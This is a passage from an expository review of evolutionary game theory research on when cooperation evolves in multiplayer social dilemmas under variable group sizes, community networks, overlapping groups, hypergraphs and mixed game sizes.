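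V·E[1/(N + 1)] − K,

where E stands for the average over all the groups an individual finds itself in. As with groups of fixed size, one type always takes over.

Let V = 4 and K = 1, and let individuals have five co-players on average. Broom and colleagues draw the group sizes from a negative binomial distribution, in which a parameter s controls the spread. A smaller s means more variable groups. Their formulas give:

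| Group sizes | Variance of N | Time alone | Time in groups of two or three | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 30 | 17% | 25% | +0.43 |
| s = 5 | 10 | 3% | 20% | −0.06 |
| s = 100 | 5.25 | 1% | 12% | −0.20 |
| Always five co-players | 0 | 0% | 0% | −0.33 |

Cooperation takes over only when group sizes vary most. The average number of co-players is the same in every row, but 1/(N + 1) rises steeply as groups get smaller and falls only slowly as they get larger, so very small groups help cooperators more than very large ones hurt them.

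In groups of up to three, a cooperator gets back more than it contributes, so there is no temptation to defect. An individual alone gains 3 by cooperating, because it keeps the full 4. When s = 1, individuals are alone a sixth of the time, which adds 0.5 to the average advantage of cooperating, while all other groups together subtract 0.07. The result depends heavily on what individuals can achieve by themselves, which Broom and colleagues consider an important and often neglected part of realistic models.

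With these payoffs, the game is a dilemma at the average group size but not at every size. It would be a strict dilemma if K exceeded V/2, since a cooperator would then lose in every group of two or more. Defection may still not win, because the definition leaves out individuals who are alone. For example, with V = 4, K = 2.1, an average of two co-players and s = 1, cooperators have an advantage of 0.10.

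In the charitable prisoner's dilemma, however, a cooperator's contribution goes entirely to the other members. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's payoff by K in groups of every size, including groups of one, so no distribution of sizes can make it advantageous. Variable group size only makes the situations in which cooperating is already advantageous more frequent, so Broom and colleagues do not regard it as a new mechanism for cooperation.

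More variable group sizes also helped cooperators in the other public goods games without a threshold. A volunteer gains only if none of its co-players volunteers, which is most likely in small groups. With V = 1.5, K = 1 and five co-players on average, the stable share of volunteers is 8.1% when s = 100 and 10% when s = 1, where sizes vary more.

### When variable sizes help and hurt

The effect is less clear when a group needs a minimum number of cooperators. Small groups may then be unable to produce anything. In the earlier game with a minimum number of contributors, let success be worth V to each member and volunteering cost 1. With five co-players on average, the formulas give these results for two versions of the game:

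| Game | Result | s = 1 | s = 5 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two volunteers needed, V = 5 | Share above which cooperation survives | 7.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Two volunteers needed, V = 5 | Stable share of volunteers | 52% | 55% | 51% |
| Six volunteers needed, V = 40 | Share above which cooperation takes over | 26% | 31% | 35% |

When two volunteers are enough, variable group sizes make it harder for cooperation to get started, and the stable share of cooperators is highest at an intermediate level of variation. When six are needed, variable group sizes make it easier, because some groups are large enough to contain six volunteers even when volunteers are uncommon. Broom and colleagues found no consistent ordering across threshold games.

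In the hawk–dove game, the effect of s on the stable share of doves depends on the value of the resource, V. With K = 1 and V = 0.5, the share is slightly higher when s = 1 (87%) than when s = 100 (85%). With V = 3, it is lower when s = 1 (11%) than when s = 100 (25%).

### Communities that rarely meet

In all these models, the groups are random samples of one population. Diogo Pires and Mark Broom put groups on a network of places in their 2024 paper, *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*. Each place is home to a community of Q individuals. An individual with home fidelity h, whose home has d neighbouring places, is at home with probability h/(h + d) and at each neighbouring place with probability 1/(h + d). If h is 4 and d is 2, it spends two thirds of its time at home. Everyone at the same place plays a group game together, and the more time two individuals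 spend together, the more likely one is to replace the other.

If h is very large, communities hardly mix, and evolution takes place at two levels. A mutant must first take over its own community, where defectors have the advantage. Once each community consists of a single type, individuals occasionally replace someone in another community. Cooperators have the advantage in these replacements because members of a cooperating community earn more than members of a defecting one. In this limit, only the number and size of the communities matter, not the layout of the network.

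With many communities, weak selection and birth-death updating, the rule that Pires and Broom derive amounts to

C_(Q−1) − D_0 > sum of (D_k − C_(k−1)) for k = 1 to Q − 1.

The left side of the rule is the advantage of a cooperating community over a defecting one. The right side adds up the defectors' advantage over the cooperators in every possible mixed community. For communities of two, the rule is R − P > T − S.

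The rule seems to give the defectors' lead a decisive role, but the terms can be rearranged to read

sum of (C_k − D_k) for k = 0 to Q − 1 > 0.

Each term is now what a player gains by switching to cooperation while its co-players stay the same. The loss to defectors within a community and the benefit of belonging to a more successful community cancel out, leaving only this private gain. In the prisoner's dilemma with equal sharing, cooperation evolves only if V/Q > K, meaning that cooperating must already benefit the individual. In the charitable version, cooperation never evolves.

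Under death-birth updating, competition between communities counts twice as much and competition within them counts less. The sum of the defectors' leads is therefore multiplied by (Q − 2)/[2(Q − 1)], which is always below one half. This factor is zero in communities of two, because the survivor fills the empty place whatever its payoff.

Cooperation can now evolve in the charitable prisoner's dilemma if V/K > Q − 1. This matches the rule for regular networks, where the ratio of benefit to cost must exceed the number of partners. The requirement is stricter when there are few communities. For communities of five, V/K must exceed 4 if there are very many, 4.26 if there are 20, and 16 if there are two.

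In games with a threshold number of cooperators, cooperation cannot evolve if the community is smaller than the threshold. If the community is large enough, cooperation evolves in the threshold volunteer's dilemma under the same condition as in the ordinary one, however many volunteers are needed. That condition is V/K > Q under birth-death updating and V/K > Q/2 under death-birth updating.

### A population without communities

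Measuring how much communities help requires comparison with a population that has none. In two-player games, random meetings completely define such a population, but in group games they don't determine the distribution of group sizes. Pires and Broom (2026), in *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities*, propose as the standard a "completely mixed" population, in which every individual is equally likely to be at any place, independently of the others.

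In a large population of this kind with an average of Q individuals per place, each individual has Q co-players on average, so its group, including itself, has an average of Q + 1 members. This is more than the average number of individuals per place because crowded places hold more individuals and empty places hold none. A fair comparison with communities of five therefore requires a completely mixed population with an average of four individuals per place.

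The table applies the rules for weak selection and large populations to this comparison. In this snowdrift game, everyone receives V if at least one member works, and those who work split the cost K.

| Game | Completely mixed, four per place | Communities of five, birth-death | Communities of five, death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable prisoner's dilemma | Never | Never | V/K > 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | V/K > 4.07 | V/K > 5 | V/K > 2.5 |
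| Volunteer's dilemma | V/K > 8.81 | V/K > 5 | V/K > 2.5 |
| Snowdrift | V/K > 3.32 | V/K > 2.28 | V/K > 0.98 |
| Hawk–dove | V/K < 0.80 | V/K < 1.30 | V/K < 1.94 |

The table shows when a lone cooperator is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over and a lone defector is less likely. In the completely mixed population, the last three games also have a range in which both are more likely than a neutral mutant to take over. In the volunteer's dilemma, this range runs from V/K = 2.65 to 8.81. It exists because volunteers do well among defectors and defectors do well among volunteers. At V/K = 4, for example, both have the advantage in the mixed population, but only defectors have it in communities with birth-death updating.

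Communities make cooperation easier in every public goods game under death-birth updating, but harder in the prisoner's dilemma under birth-death updating. The completely mixed population has some very small groups, where individuals do better by cooperating, while everyone in the communities is always in a group of five. Someone who compared the two populations without accounting for group size could easily mistake its effect for an effect of community structure.

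Pires and Broom also simulated intermediate degrees of mixing for 12 individuals with death-birth updating, V = 2 and K = 1. Mixing generally hurt cooperators in the public goods games. In the charitable prisoner's dilemma, cooperators had practically no chance when home fidelity was low. Six communities of two supported cooperation over a wider range of home fidelity than four communities of three.

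The network's layout matters once communities mix. When individuals mostly stayed at home, cooperators in public goods games did better on a ring or a star than on a network where every place was connected to every other, because they met fewer outsiders. When individuals were more likely to visit a given neighbouring place than to stay at home, the star became worse for cooperators in every public goods game except the charitable one, because large groups gathered at its centre. Doves benefited from this gathering.

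### Losing every game and still earning more

People often belong to several groups at once. In *Spatial public goods games on any population structure*, Wang and Su (2024) study networks in which each individual hosts a public goods game for itself and its neighbours. An individual with three neighbours therefore plays in four groups, its own and one hosted by each neighbour. Every cooperator contributes 1 to each of its groups. Each group multiplies its total contributions by r and shares the result equally among its members. An individual's success depends on its average payoff per game.

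One of their examples compares a cooperator with a neighbouring defector. With r = 4.5, the payoffs are:

| Group | Cooperators in it | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the defector | 1 of 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hosted by the cooperator | 2 of 4 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Hosted by the cooperator's second neighbour | 3 of 5 | 1.7 | – |
| Hosted by the cooperator's third neighbour | 2 of 3 | 2 | – |
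| Hosted by the defector's other neighbour | None | – | 0 |
| **Average** | | **1.36** | **1.25** |

The cooperator earns 1 less than the defector in each of the two groups they share. Its total payoff is still higher whenever r exceeds 360/89 (about 4.04), because its other groups contain cooperators and the defector's other group does not.

The example shows that a cooperator can lose an encounter without losing the competition, but it does not show that cooperation can overcome temptation. At r = 4.5, the cooperator contributes 1 per game and gets back an average of 1.26 from its own contribution, so it would earn less by defecting everywhere. One of Wang and Su's main results, that cooperation succeeds on a large star if r > 4, does not show this either. A leaf plays in a group of two and in the hub's very large group. It contributes 2 in total and gets back r/2 from those contributions,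 so the leaf itself gains by cooperating exactly when r > 4.

On other networks, selection can favour cooperation even when players gain by defecting. On a large square grid with groups of five, a player gains by defecting whenever r is below 5, but under death-birth updating selection favours cooperation once r exceeds 3.57. If individuals instead compare themselves with a random neighbour, r has to exceed 5. Joining two large stars at their hubs lowers the required r from 4 to 2.67 under this comparison rule and to 1.82 under death-birth updating, even though the leaves still lose by cooperating.

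Overlap between groups helps cooperators only if it is partial. When everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, every group contains the whole population, so a defector's lead of 1 in each game is also its lead overall, and no value of r can overcome it. The 2013 review *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* describes a similar advantage in simulations with very large groups, where players can collect payoffs separately from their direct opponents. The review adds that rare defectors also earn a large reward in such groups, which limits the benefit.

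### Whom to imitate

In Wang and Su's model, the network of neighbours determines the groups. A hypergraph represents groups directly, using "hyperedges" that can each connect any number of individuals, whereas an ordinary link connects two.

*Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule b/c > k to large hypergraphs in which everyone belongs to k groups of the same size. In each group, a cooperator loses c and gives b to every co-player. With death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation if b/c > k, where k now counts groups instead of partners. As on ordinary networks, clustering means that a cooperator receives b more in benefits than a rival defector does, but it loses kc by cooperating. Larger groups do not change the required ratio b/c, but each cooperator must give b to more people.

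This game is equivalent to a set of two-player games, so the group structure adds nothing new. Public goods whose value does not rise in proportion to the number of cooperators have no such equivalent. For groups of three in which everyone belongs to four groups, Sheng and colleagues' formula gives these minimum ratios of a first contribution's total value to its cost:

| Value of each further contribution | On the hypergraph | With very many groups per individual |
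|---|---|---|
| Half the previous one | 3.59 | 4.24 |
| The same | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| One and a half times the previous one | 1.68 | 2.18 |

The last column corresponds to a well-mixed population, so the hypergraph makes cooperation easier in all three cases.

The outcome also depends on whom individuals imitate. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, vary how many of its groups an individual samples and how many members it consults in each. The individual then copies one of these people, favouring those with higher average payoffs. In the linear public goods game, if everyone belongs to four groups of five, the formula requires these multipliers:

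| People consulted | Chance that two of them come from different groups | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Several from one group | 0% | 5 |
| Everyone in all four groups | 80% | 4 |
| One from each of several groups | 100% | 3.82 |

If all the people consulted belong to the same group, the cooperators among them have played against the defectors they now compete with. Cooperation then succeeds only when r exceeds the group size, at which point nobody is tempted to defect. When the people consulted come from different groups, fewer of the competing cooperators and defectors have played against each other.

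Lin and colleagues call this chance "information diversity" and prove that, under weak selection, more of it helps cooperation in every multiplayer social dilemma. Their definition of a social dilemma requires partner preference, a higher payoff for mutual cooperation than for mutual defection, and defectors who never earn less than the cooperators in their group and earn more in at least one mixed group. It does not require a temptation to switch. The proof assumes that all groups are the same size and that everyone belongs to the same number of groups, but simulations on less regular hypergraphs, including some built from empirical data, show the same pattern.

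Imitating successful groups instead of successful individuals can remove the defectors' advantage more directly, because groups with many cooperators have higher average payoffs. In *When groups attract* (2026), both kinds of imitation rule evolve together with cooperation. On large, sparse hypergraphs, cooperation spreads most easily when groups are of intermediate size.

### Mixing games of different sizes

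Group interactions can also change the outcome by changing the game. In *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023) mix two-player and three-player games. The two-player game is a prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, S = −0.5, T = 1.5 and P = 0. The three-player game has the same payoffs when a player's two partners behave alike. When one partner cooperates and the other defects, the player earns G for cooperating and W for defecting.

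The new result depends on G being larger than W, so that a player does better by cooperating if exactly one partner cooperates. In the main example, G − W is 2.5. If fewer than a third of the games have three players, cooperators die out. Just above a third, a stable mixture with about half cooperators appears suddenly, which is why Civilini and colleagues call the transition explosive. Full defection remains stable, so cooperation also needs enough cooperators at the start. When half the games have three players, cooperators die out if they start below 21% of the population and settle at 79% if they start above it. Simulations with 1,000 individuals who played an average of 20 games each closely matched these predictions, which assume a well-mixed population.

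This is a weaker solution to the prisoner's dilemma than it appears. If G were smaller than W, players would do better by defecting in every game of either size, and cooperation could not survive in a well-mixed population under any mix of the two sizes. The main example also violates partner preference. With partner preference, G could be at most 1, the payoff when all three cooperate, and W at least 0, the payoff when all three defect, so G − W could not exceed 1. At that limit, cooperation could still survive according to the formula, but only if more than two thirds of the games have three players. Defectors would earn more than cooperators in every group containing both in that game too.

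Llabrés and Sadekar (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, find that when additional cooperators reinforce or weaken one another's contributions, mixing group sizes can also produce two stable states that both include cooperators. In one, everyone cooperates, and in the other, cooperators and defectors coexist. Hypergraphs in which a few individuals belong to very many groups promoted cooperation, but the result depended on where the first cooperators were and on whether those few individuals shared groups with one another.
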